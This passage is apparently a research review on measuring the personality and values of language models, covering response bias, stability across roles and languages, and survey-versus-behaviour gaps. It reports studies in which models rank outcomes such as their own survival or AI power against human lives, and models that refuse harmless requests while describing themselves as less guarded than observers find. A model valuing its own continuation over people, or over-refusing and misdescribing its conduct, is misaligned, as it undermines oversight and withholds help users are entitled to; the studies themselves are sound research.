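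Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this logic to test 56 models on personality and attitudes to risk. They separated a trait from a bias towards one end of the scale by comparing answers to statements worded in favour of the trait with answers to statements worded against it. For example, a model might average 4.2 on items such as "I worry about things" and 3.6 on items such as "I keep my cool", on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Half the difference between these averages, 0.3, is the trait, so the model is slightly neurotic. The midpoint between the two averages is 3.9, so the model is biased by 0.9 points towards high numbers.

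If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on one kind of item should have low averages on the other. Among 20,993 people, the correlations were indeed negative, between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five personality traits. Among the models they were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. Meyer and colleagues convert such a correlation *r* into the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias:

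Share from bias = (1 + r) / 2

The share was 81 to 90 percent for models and 9 to 16 percent for people. Five models, all open and most very small, gave every item the same number. Excluding them lowered the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74, which still corresponds to a share of 78 to 87 percent.

The bias also explained which questionnaires looked reliable. Alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 on those with no or almost no reversed items, but around zero or below on balanced ones. Across 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks, the share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the internal consistency of the models' answers, compared with −0.41 for people's. The pattern persisted when Meyer and colleagues reversed the order of the options, showed the models earlier items or used their probabilities instead of their written answers. It also hardly changed when they excluded reversed items that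 contained a negation, so trouble with negated sentences did not explain it.

Of the 56 models behind the 81 to 90 percent figure, 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and half of those had no more than about 7.5 billion. The ten commercial models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had less bias, but the correlation among them was still positive. Ten models are too few for a firm estimate. The percentages also describe differences between models, so they do not show that a particular model's answers are mostly bias.

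Meyer and colleagues conclude that the profiles are artefacts of the instrument rather than properties of the models. This goes slightly too far, because they also found that each model's bias was fairly stable within the same kind of instrument. A stable bias is a property of the model, though not the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure. A researcher may therefore be able to recognise a model by its answers without learning anything about its personality. This helps to reconcile their results with those of a second paper. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that repeated questionnaires contain stable information about which model is answering.

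The test did not include value surveys, which differ in how well their scoring protects against such a bias. In Hofstede's individualism formula, a constant preference for high or low numbers cancels out. On the map, a preference for high numbers makes a model look traditional on the question about God but secular on the one about abortion, and the two effects partly cancel. Schwartz's portraits have no reversed items, so researchers usually subtract each respondent's average. If they skip this step, they may mistake a general tendency to answer "like me" for strong values of every kind.

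### What 45 questionnaires have in common

Reversed items do not remove every shared influence. A model that gives socially desirable answers will agree that it is kind and disagree that it is cruel, so its answers would count as a trait under Meyer and colleagues' method.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, looked for such influences in the answers of 50 models to 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, values, emotions and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, using the weights that best captured how the models differed, then applied principal component analysis to the 45 scores. The first component explained 47.1 percent of the variance between models, and the second 12.0 percent. Reducing each questionnaire to a single score had already discarded many of the differences between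 items, so the first figure does not mean that one tendency determines nearly half of each answer.

Plisiecki and colleagues suspected that the component reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. To test this, they had the models answer again as a typical human. A model that doesn't report feeling dizzy or sad can still estimate how often people do, so the models should disagree less about such items in this role. They then scored the models on their original answers, giving more weight to items on which disagreement had fallen more. These scores correlated with the component at 0.86.

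Three psychology interns who did not know the hypothesis also rated items on six properties, including how much an item concerns inner life and how good an impression agreeing with it would make. In a joint analysis of 289 items, agreeing with items about inner life tended to go with a high position on the component (standardized coefficient 0.23), and agreeing with socially desirable items tended to go with a low position (−0.41). A model at the low end therefore tends to endorse statements that make a good impression and to avoid claiming feelings. GPT-5.4-Pro scored lowest, and Command-R7B, a small model from 2024, scored highest.

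Social desirability has somewhat more support than claimed experience because its coefficient is larger. But all six properties together explained only 22.1 percent of the variation in how items related to the component. A tendency to agree with every item is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because items on loneliness and impulsivity correlated negatively with the component, while those on emotional overwhelm and friendship at work correlated positively. Capability may also matter, since GPT-5.4-Pro scored far below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored far below Gemini 2.5 Flash, but two pairs are weak evidence.

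If the same influences affect the map's items, a model's answer about its happiness may reflect how readily it claims to have feelings, and its answer about trusting people may reflect what its developers consider a pleasant reply. Both answers would still affect its position on the self-expression axis.

### Schwartz's circle and the relations between answers

Response bias can also hide the pattern that Schwartz's circle predicts, in which neighbouring values correlate most and opposite ones least. Suppose the true scores for power and universalism correlate at −0.4 across models, and the tendency to answer "like me" varies as much between models as each value does. The raw ratings will then correlate at (−0.4 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.3, and the two conflicting values will appear compatible.

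Subtracting each model's average rating removes the bias but forces the ten value scores to add up to zero, so a model that scores higher on one value must score lower on others. If the scores have equal variances, their correlations average −1/9, or −0.11, even when the answers are random. A negative correlation between power and universalism is therefore weak evidence for the circle in models. To support the circle, the correlations have to fall steadily as the distance between values around it increases.

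Jindřich Libovický examined the relations between answers more generally in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*. He put 143 WVS questions to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking all the questions in one conversation and treating each repetition of the conversation as a respondent. He calculated the correlation between the answers to every pair of questions and compared the table of correlations with the same table for a country's human respondents. He calls the overall difference between the two tables the self-correlation distance.

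The measure can detect differences that don't show up in averages. Suppose half the people in a country answer 1 to both of two questions and the other half answer 10 to both. A model that answers 1 and 10 in half of its conversations, and 10 and 1 in the rest, has the same average and spread on each question. But people who answer high on one question also answer high on the other, while the model answers low on the other.

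The table compares the models with respondents in the United States. The squared differences are averages over the questions, with answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so 0.022 corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.15. "Fixed" means the software always took the most probable token, and "sampled" means it drew tokens at random. The self-correlation distances are for sampled answers.

| Model | Prompt | Squared difference, fixed | Squared difference, sampled | Self-correlation distance |
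|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | number only | 0.094 | 0.041 | 1.17 |
| Mistral 7B | reasoning first | 0.188 | 0.022 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | number only | 0.098 | 0.073 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3 8B | reasoning first | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | number only | 0.082 | 0.074 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | reasoning first | 0.199 | 0.062 | 1.25 |
| EuroLLM 9B | number only | 0.165 | 0.059 | 1.56 |
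| EuroLLM 9B | reasoning first | 0.130 | 0.125 | 1.74 |

Sampling brought every model closer to American averages. With sampling, reasoning before answering brought three of the four models closer still, but it moved EuroLLM further away. The squared difference between pairs of countries ranged from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. The same Mistral model could therefore seem about as close to Americans as another Western country, or much further from them than Iran is from Germany, depending only on the method used to select its words.

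When Mistral's average answers were closest to people's, the correlations between its answers were some of its least similar to people's. The self-correlation distance was 1.62, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between countries, and its answers were more strongly correlated with one another than people's are. Libovický describes such patterns as overly rigid. Answering all the questions in one conversation may contribute to this rigidity, because the model can see its earlier answers and stay consistent with them.

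Some of the distance may also be noise. Libovický recommends dozens of samples, and with 50 conversations, two unrelated questions will typically show a chance correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative. With the 2,596 American respondents, the figure is 0.02. The extra noise in the small sample makes any model look less like a population than it is. Noise is unlikely to explain the large differences between models, such as the gap between 1.17 and 2.13 when they gave only a number, unless the models differed greatly in how many usable conversations they had.

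## Tests that change the role, setting or language

A model may have a good reason to answer differently when it is told to answer as a nurse or write a Reddit post, or when the question is translated for readers in another country, but not when the answer options are simply reversed. Researchers who change the role, setting or language therefore have to decide whether the new situation justified a different answer before counting the change as instability.

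### One set of values or many perspectives

*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* describes a model as a "superposition of perspectives" rather than as an individual with one set of values that shows more or less clearly depending on the situation. Because a model learns from text by many writers, it can express many different sets of values, and the prompt makes it more likely to express one of them. Every prompt has some language, format and tone, so on this account no prompt can reveal what the model values apart from any perspective.

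The two accounts predict different results when the context has nothing to do with values. A chat about grammar should hardly affect an individual's priorities, but it might shift a model towards another perspective. The paper tested this on a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023, with questions from the PVQ and the VSM. The questions followed a short conversation (about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke) or a Wikipedia paragraph about a music genre, or appeared in an unusual format such as C++ code. The conversations and the formats each significantly changed the scores on all ten of Schwartz's values and all six of Hofstede's dimensions. The music paragraphs did so for thirteen of the sixteen. For example, the model scored higher on indulgence after the joke than after the grammar lesson, and lower on benevolence in C++ than in a chat.

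These results are evidence against GPT-3.5 having fixed values, but the number of statistically significant changes does not show how large they were. The researchers repeated each set-up with 50 different orders of the options, which is enough to make even small shifts significant. People's answers seem to be steadier, at least on personality tests. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that people's scores stayed much the same when the questionnaire was reworded, while models' scores varied.

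The perspectives account is also hard to refute, because its supporters can explain a stable answer by saying that the contexts happened to evoke the same perspective. A model could have a strong default perspective and behave like an individual until something in the prompt displaces it. It is more useful to measure how much the answers change and which changes to the prompt affect them.

### Characters who talk about chess

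Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Stick to your Role!* for 21 models from the LLaMa-2, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families, which newer models have since replaced. In each conversation, a model played one of 60 Tolkien characters or one of 50 real people and exchanged a few messages on one of five topics with a second copy of itself, which played a human user. The first copy then answered a PVQ item. The researchers asked each item separately after the same conversation, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

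The study calculated two kinds of stability. Rank-order stability here measures whether the characters that one model plays keep the same order on a value across conversations. If Gandalf scores above Frodo and Frodo above Sauron on benevolence after a conversation about chess, the three should keep that order after a joke. Ipsative stability measures whether one respondent keeps the ten values in the same order. If Gandalf puts benevolence above tradition and tradition above power after one conversation, he should do so after the others.

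Mixtral 8x7B Instruct had the highest rank-order stability, with an average correlation of 0.43 for Tolkien's characters and 0.50 for real people. Qwen 72B reached 0.24 and 0.46, the two GPT-3.5 versions were between 0.15 and 0.20 for Tolkien's characters, and the LLaMa-2 and Phi models did worse. Kovač and colleagues compared these figures with two long-term studies of people, which found correlations of 0.57 for children between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 for adults between 20 and 28. The models were clearly less stable, since their correlations were lower after only a change of conversation topic than people's were after years.

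However, this tests how models play assigned roles. Kovač and colleagues came closer to measuring the models' own values when they assigned no role and measured ipsative stability. Mixtral reached 0.84 and Qwen 72B 0.73, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 in the two studies of people. The researchers rightly decline to conclude that these models are as stable as people, since the models faced a much easier test. Position bias may also have raised the figures. They calculated ipsative stability separately for each order of the options, and a model that always picked the first option would produce the same profile after every conversation if that order stayed fixed.

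As conversations grew longer, Mixtral's rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15 after 43, while its ipsative stability hardly changed. Together these results mean that the characters were losing their assigned perspectives and converging on a common profile. This fits a model with a strong default better than one that any context can shift in any direction. Kovač and colleagues suspect that the default comes from training models to be assistants.

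*Stable Personas* (2026), which did not study values, found that models kept describing themselves as their assigned persona, but observers saw less and less of it in the models' behavior as the conversation went on. A questionnaire may therefore overstate how well a model is keeping to its role.

Kovač and colleagues also tested whether PVQ scores predicted behaviour by having each character decide how many of ten coins to give to a beggar. In the more stable models, characters who scored high on benevolence and universalism gave more, and those who scored high on power and achievement gave less. But the relationships were weak, and even Mixtral's correlation between benevolence and donations was below 0.3.

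Much of this weakness probably comes from noise. Mixtral's rank-order stability was only 0.31 for donations and 0.43 for PVQ scores. The correlation between two such noisy measures will not normally exceed about √(0.43 × 0.31) = 0.37, even if a character's values fully determine its generosity. The result is therefore poor evidence that the characters' values and conduct diverged, though it does show that a single PVQ score was of little use for predicting a single donation.

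### Newer models and ordinary jobs

The same team has since tested newer models, up to Qwen3 and Llama 4, for the Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*. The table gives some results for simulated people. Stress measures how badly the answers fit Schwartz's circle (0 is perfect, 0.1 is fair and 0.2 is poor). The comparative fit index measures how well the items group into the values they are meant to measure, and researchers usually want it above 0.90.

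| Model | Rank-order stability | Stress | Comparative fit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Phi-4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

The scores are not strictly comparable with those of 2024 because the Flowers Team used new characters, gave each one a different topic and added much longer texts. But Mixtral scored lower than before, so the new test seems to be harder, and the high scores of newer models are probably a real improvement. The best models keep Joan of Arc more traditional than Elvis whatever the topic. However, none of the 31 models reached a comparative fit index of 0.90, which means that their characters' answers do not relate to one another as Schwartz's theory predicts. Good scores on this test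 show that a model can keep many perspectives apart on request, not that it has stable values of its own.

Roles can also be ordinary jobs. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) gave five open models the ten items of the Inglehart–Welzel map, using 234 occupations in openings such as "You are an average human being working as an accountant". Averaged over the models, most occupational fields stayed on the self-expression side, near Protestant Europe. Auditing, insurance and cybersecurity moved towards the secular end, while religion and theology moved towards the traditional end.

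Eren and colleagues conclude that job titles evoke structured value patterns. Those patterns could reflect accurate knowledge or stereotypes. Distinguishing the two would require survey answers from real auditors and theologians, since a comparison with the positions of countries is not enough. The narrow range of the answers is also not clear evidence of a fixed Western default, because a Swedish nurse and a Swedish accountant may well resemble each other more than Swedes resemble Jordanians.

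### Choices made while writing a news article or a Reddit post

A task can change the setting without telling the model to be somebody else. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a fifth, neutral condition, the models received only the question. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models could reason in up to 768 tokens before choosing, and they saw each pair of options in both orders.

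In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were matters of fact, such as life expectancy. Each of 300 tests compared one model's choices on one trait between two settings. The choices differed in 37 percent of the tests, with rates of 40 percent for taste and 31 percent for fact. The rate for Llama 3.3 70B was also 37 percent, compared with 10 percent when only the wording of the prompt changed and 5 percent when the temperature changed.

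Relative to its own average, every model favoured richer countries more in the neutral condition and poorer ones more in the video script. On matters of taste, Qwen3, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards poorer countries overall, and testing only the neutral condition would have understated that lean. An empty prompt is therefore one setting among others, as the perspectives account predicts.

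The second experiment applied Mazeika and colleagues' method of estimating utilities to 50 outcomes, such as averting a death, receiving a million dollars or preventing an AI's shutdown. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But 61 percent of the outcomes ranked significantly differently in at least one of the ten pairs of settings. The table gives averages over the five models.

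| Type of outcome | Average change in rank (out of 50) | Significant changes |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 3.1 | 34% |
| Human life | 2.9 | 24% |
| The model's own survival and values | 2.7 | 22% |
| Power for AI systems | 2.7 | 19% |
| Money | 2.1 | 20% |
| World events | 1.4 | 7% |

An average change of two or three places is small, but it can affect important comparisons. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when it was writing the video script, and for none in the other three settings.

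Trhlik and colleagues also calculated the ratio of one outcome's utility to another's, with "no change" set at zero. Suppose averting a death has a utility of 2.0 and a million dollars 1.0 in the neutral condition, but 1.8 and 0.6 in a Reddit post. The ratio then rises from 2 to 3, a 1.5-fold shift. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio over the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. This exaggerates the typical difference because it compares the two most extreme settings; the typical shift between two settings was 1.55-fold. Ratios also become unstable when a utility is close to zero, so the shifts of more than 38-fold in the top 5 percent of pairs mean little.

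These ratios also don't show how far the exchange rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life would move, because Mazeika and colleagues calculated the number of lives with equal utility, not a ratio of utilities. But the experiment undermines the assumption behind both kinds of figure, that one number holds for a model in every task. It leaves the broader claim mostly intact. The models preferred saving lives to small sums of money in every setting, though the 0.96 is high partly because the list includes both nuclear war and a gift of one dollar.

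These changes don't necessarily mean that the models' values changed. The video script in particular made the model speak as the user, much as a ghostwriter argues for a client's priorities. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a change in preferences from a change in what the model infers the user expects. The differences between models fit the second explanation fairly well. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, was the most sensitive to the setting, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least. By contrast, larger models are usually more stable when the wording changes. Capable models may be better at both ignoring irrelevant details and adapting to a task, but five models are too few to establish this.

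### The Political Compass in three languages

Translating a questionnaire changes both its language and its exact wording. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) tried to separate these changes using the Political Compass, which is a 62-statement test of political opinions, not a value survey. It scores respondents from −10 to 10 on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

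The researchers gave the official test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large four times each in English, Spanish and French. They repeated it with new machine translations into Spanish and French, and with paraphrases in all three languages, made by translating the statements into German and back. The table shows some of the differences from English. Positive numbers mean further right or more authoritarian.

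| Model and axis | Language | Official version | New translation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, economic | French | 4.78 | 5.63 | 2.59 |
| GPT-3.5, economic | Spanish | 2.13 | 2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.2, economic | French | −1.72 | −1.63 | −3.06 |
| Qwen-2.5, economic | Spanish | 0.00 | 0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large, economic | Spanish | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |
| Mistral Large, social | French | −2.04 | −2.27 | −1.67 |

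The new translations gave similar results, so the official translations are not the main cause of the differences. Paraphrasing the statements changed the results more. GPT-3.5's shift to the right in Spanish disappeared, and a new shift to the left appeared in Qwen-2.5. Much of this probably comes from changes in the English answers used for comparison. Paraphrasing the English statements moved four of the five models to the right by between 0.9 and 2.5 units, about as much as many of the shifts attributed to language. On another political test, GPT-3.5 again showed no shift to the right in Spanish.

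The models' broad positions were steadier. On the official versions, all five were on the economic left in all three languages, and only GPT-3.5 in French was on the authoritarian side. That exception was marginal, since the new French translation put GPT-3.5 just on the libertarian side. The order of the models was less stable. Four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order between English and another language, depending on the axis. In Spanish, all four reversals on the economic axis involved Mistral Large, which was furthest right in English and furthest left in Spanish.

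Other studies disagree about how much language matters. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, Helwe and co-authors (2025) found that changing the language of the Political Compass moved 15 models about two and a half times as far as assigning them a nationality. Weeber and co-authors (2026) found hardly any differences between five European languages on 239 statements from voting advice websites. But they tested only the six models, out of 15 screened, that answered robustly, which may have excluded the models most likely to change with the language. Models also kept nearly the same order in English and Russian on the GYROval scenarios.

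### Whether a language brings its speakers' values with it

If prompting a model in a language moves its answers towards the views of that language's speakers, a model asked in Danish should answer more like Danes do, especially if its Danish is good. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, using survey results from the WVS and the European Values Study. They had the models imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, without naming a country or asking for the model's own view. GPT-3.5 classified each imagined answer as for or against, and they compared the share in favour on each topic with the share among real respondents.

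The models were Google's Gemma, several versions of OpenAI's GPT and, in the published version, the OLMo models of the research institute AI2. In all four languages, Gemma models with better language skills gave answers closer to those of the language's speakers. The results for the GPT and OLMo models were inconsistent, so a model that is fluent in Danish does not reliably express Danish values.

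A model's consistency was a better predictor of its similarity to people than its language skills were, partly because noisy answers cannot correlate strongly with anything. Rystrøm and colleagues report that the models were less consistent than people, especially outside English. They measured people's consistency by drawing repeated samples from the survey data, and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between samples. The comparison favours people because they all answered the same wording, while the models' prompts varied.

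An older experiment also suggests that researchers can mistake instability for cultural influence. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) further trained small mT5 models on text in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian, then tested them on 237 WVS questions in 13 languages. Many answers changed, but on average only 14 percent of the changes occurred with just one of the four training languages, so most had little to do with the language of the new text.

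Bilingual people may also answer differently in each of their languages, perhaps because they imagine a different audience. Neither Levy Yeyati and colleagues nor Rystrøm and colleagues asked bilingual people the same questions, so their results cannot show whether changing the language affects models more than it affects people.

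## Comparisons of survey answers with model behaviour

A company that wants its assistant to follow rules cannot rely on survey answers alone, because a model that rejects rule-breaking in every questionnaire answer may still break a rule to finish a task.

Several research teams have compared models' questionnaire answers with the same models' choices, advice and free text. Most found a weak connection, but several of these studies have flaws that would lower the correlation even for a model with stable values.

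### What a fair comparison needs

The survey question and the behaviour it is compared with have to involve the same value. A model that rates security as important and then advises a bored accountant to change careers has not contradicted itself, because the advice should depend on what the accountant wants. The stakes should also be similar. Someone who values honesty may praise a friend's bad soup and still refuse to lie in court, so a study of only her polite lies would underestimate how much honesty affects her behaviour.

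The survey and the measure of behaviour must also both be reliable, since noise limits how high their correlation can be. If the limit is 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.30 gives a corrected estimate of 0.50 (0.30 divided by 0.60). The models must also differ in how they behave, because otherwise there are no differences for the survey answers to predict.

Researchers calculate these correlations in two ways. Some take one model and check whether the values it rates highest are also the ones it chooses most often. Others take one trait and check whether the models that score highest on it in the survey also show it most in their behaviour. The two methods can give different results. If every model puts benevolence first and power last in both its ratings and its choices, the correlation across values will be high, but the small differences between models may be noise.

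### Ten values in dilemmas from Reddit

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared PVQ answers with choices in everyday dilemmas. They collected 3,000 Reddit posts about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 each wrote one possible action for each of Schwartz's ten values, and the researchers divided the 20 actions among five questions with four options each. In one post, a mother is upset that her son's father wants to take the boy to his new girlfriend's house without consulting her. The options included insisting on having a say in future, proposing a meeting with the father, and concentrating on how much her son will enjoy the bouncy castle.

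Ten models answered the PVQ and these questions. Five were American (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick) and five Chinese (Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6 and GLM-4.5). Newer versions have since replaced most of them. For comparison, 47 people in the United States completed the PVQ and about 110 of the questions.

The models agreed closely with one another. On the PVQ, they favoured self-direction, universalism and benevolence, and every pair of models correlated above 0.85 except those that included Gemini. On the dilemmas, every pair correlated at 0.99 or 1.00. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of this difference is noise, since most models' profiles are averaged over 75,000 answers (15,000 questions in five wordings), while a person's is averaged over about 110.

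The PVQ results also hardly changed with the language. Each model's scores on the Chinese and English versions correlated at between 0.954 and 0.991. The researchers did not translate the dilemmas. The wording of the prompt mattered more than the language. Across the five prompts, scores typically varied by 9.3 percent of their average on the PVQ and 2.5 percent on the dilemmas. But the PVQ prompts were not equivalent, since one told the model to answer as if it were an individual reflecting on its internal state, and another asked about its actual behaviour.

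The correlation between PVQ scores and choices was only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Huang and colleagues call this a "knowledge–action gap". However, each correlation is based on only ten values, so the 95 percent confidence interval for 0.32 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. Averaging over ten models hardly narrows it, because their profiles are nearly identical. The data are compatible with either no relation or a strong one, and the difference between 0.32 and 0.41 is uninformative.

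The agreement on the dilemmas also raises doubts about what the choices measure. The people's average profile correlated at 0.99 with the models', which suggests that the content of the options largely determined the result. GPT-4o and Qwen wrote the options to express different values, not to be equally sensible. If the hedonistic option is usually bad advice for someone in debt, nearly everybody will avoid it, including people who value pleasure. The frequency of hedonistic choices would then measure how often the hedonistic option is good advice.

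In a second experiment, four of the models received a value together with each question. Under "value selection", they had to pick the action that best expressed the value, and they were right 88.7 percent of the time on average. Under "value adoption", they had to answer as a person who strongly holds that value. Accuracy fell, most of all for Gemini, which lost 3.9 percentage points on average and 6.6 points for the value "achievement". On questions that a model had answered correctly under value selection, the drop reached 10 percent.

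Huang and colleagues conclude that models resist playing such roles. A simpler explanation is that questions about value adoption have no single correct answer, since a person who strongly values achievement also cares about other things and will not always choose the most ambitious action. The drop of 10 percent also comes partly from how Huang and colleagues selected the questions, because if a model starts with a perfect score, any inconsistency can only lower it.

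### Ratings, choices and free answers in the same situations

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower correlation. It tested 35 configurations of open models, including versions of Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and Llama 3, on 5,144 situations from four existing collections. Each model wrote a short free answer to every situation, and software scored the answers for Schwartz's ten values. For the 14 configurations with usable data, the median rank correlation between a model's PVQ profile and its free-answer profile was 0.037.

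The models' ratings may still be related to what they write. The PVQ describes people with general priorities, whereas many of the situations concern specific conflicts over the use of AI. The scoring was also noisy. The main program found no value in almost half of the free answers, and its scores correlated at only 0.31 with those of another program. Three human annotators also agreed only moderately on which values an answer expressed.

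In a fairer comparison from the same study, the models also rated several prewritten responses to each situation one at a time and chose between them in pairs. The table gives the median rank correlations between the resulting value profiles.

| Comparison | Same situations? | Median correlation | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ and free answers | No | 0.04 | 14 |
| Ratings and free answers | Yes | 0.43 | 17 |
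| Choices and free answers | Yes | 0.50 | 17 |
| Ratings and choices | Yes | 0.73 | 17 |

Ratings were clearly related to free answers when the situations matched (0.43), but not when they differed (0.04). This suggests that mismatched content caused much of the apparent gap. Chetvergov and colleagues treat all these figures as exploratory because, in every collection, too few answers received usable value scores.

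Another measure of consistency, which used no value scores, was how often a model chose the response it had rated higher. In the ten configurations that met all the study's criteria, the median was 73 percent, where chance would give 50. Qwen3.6 27B reached 86 percent. Ratings had only six steps, and ties counted as half a success, so these figures somewhat understate how well the ratings predicted choices.

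Later, the models chose between their own free-form answer and the prewritten responses. All 17 configurations that met the criteria preferred their own answer, with a median score of 0.79 on a scale from −1 (always choosing the prewritten response) to 1 (always choosing their own). This shows that the models' choices were consistent with what they wrote, but not necessarily that the same values guided both, because a model may prefer its own answer for its style or level of detail.

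A model can respond differently in different formats without contradicting itself. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to building a support network, preferred a different response in every direct comparison, and recommended a divorce lawyer when it wrote its own answer. These suggestions are compatible, since a friend could reasonably give all of them.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared models' stated values with their choices of action, one value at a time. They combined 56 values from Schwartz's theory with settings made up of one of 12 countries and one of 11 topics, such as health in Nigeria. For each combination, they generated one action that fits the value and one that goes against it, 14,784 actions in all. One action that fits social power, for example, is deciding which doctor the family visits and making sure that everyone follows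 the recommendations. The models first stated whether they agreed with a value in a given setting, then chose between the two actions.

Shen and colleagues measured how well the models' stated values matched their actions with an F1 score, which is 1 when the two agree perfectly. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.564, and GPT-3.5-turbo lowest, at 0.179, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 in between. They conclude that stated values and actions are substantially misaligned.

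GPT-4o-mini's statement and action agreed in 84.5 percent of 7,392 cases and conflicted in the other 1,144. The F1 score is lower because the researchers coded disagreement with a value as 1 and agreement as 0, and the usual F1 score ignores cases in which the statement and action are both coded 0. But the 84.5 percent figure overstates the model's consistency, since GPT-4o-mini agreed with most of the values and many matches would occur by chance.

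Choosing between two sentences is also not much closer to real behaviour than rating a value. Khan and colleagues' cover-letter task was more like real work, but they did not test whether a model's survey answers predicted which applicant it chose.

### A questionnaire about what models do

Questions written for people may fit models badly, which could explain the weak correlations. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with a questionnaire about things models do. He started from 12 tendencies that researchers had described in models, such as refusing harmless requests, hedging and apologising. He then wrote 240 statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and 60 scenarios with four options each.

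The 25 models came from 17 developers and included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every item 30 times in fresh conversations. A factor analysis grouped 100 of the statements into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire's reliability was excellent by the usual standards. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each trait, and scores from the two halves of the repetitions correlated at 0.965 or more.

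Contreras measured behaviour by sending the models 20 ordinary requests five times each, with four requests per trait. The 151 human raters judged 300 of the 2,500 replies. The table shows how well the models' self-descriptions matched these ratings, before and after correction for unreliability.

| Trait | Correlation with human ratings | Reliability of human ratings | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
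| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The result for guardedness is the most convincing. People could see which models were cautious, and their ratings were reliable enough to allow a correlation of almost 0.8, yet the models' self-descriptions did not match those ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but the raters judged it far more guarded than average.

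Verbosity was a partial exception. Its corrected correlation of 0.71 would be strong, but with only 25 models, the interval for the uncorrected correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-described verbosity also hardly predicted the number of words in a reply (a correlation of 0.12).

Noise in the ratings therefore does not explain the gap, but the small set of requests might. Four requests per trait cover few of the situations where a model could be cautious or bold, whereas the questionnaire is about its typical behaviour. Contreras also found a gap within the questionnaire. The models' rankings on the statements were unrelated to their rankings on scenarios about the same tendency, with an average correlation of −0.07. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from the rating format rather than from a difference between self-description and conduct.

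In the same study, self-described responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by three judge models, but only at 0.18 with ratings by people who read some of the same replies. A researcher who relied on the judge models alone would have concluded that the questionnaire predicts behaviour fairly well.

### Authoritarian statements and realistic requests

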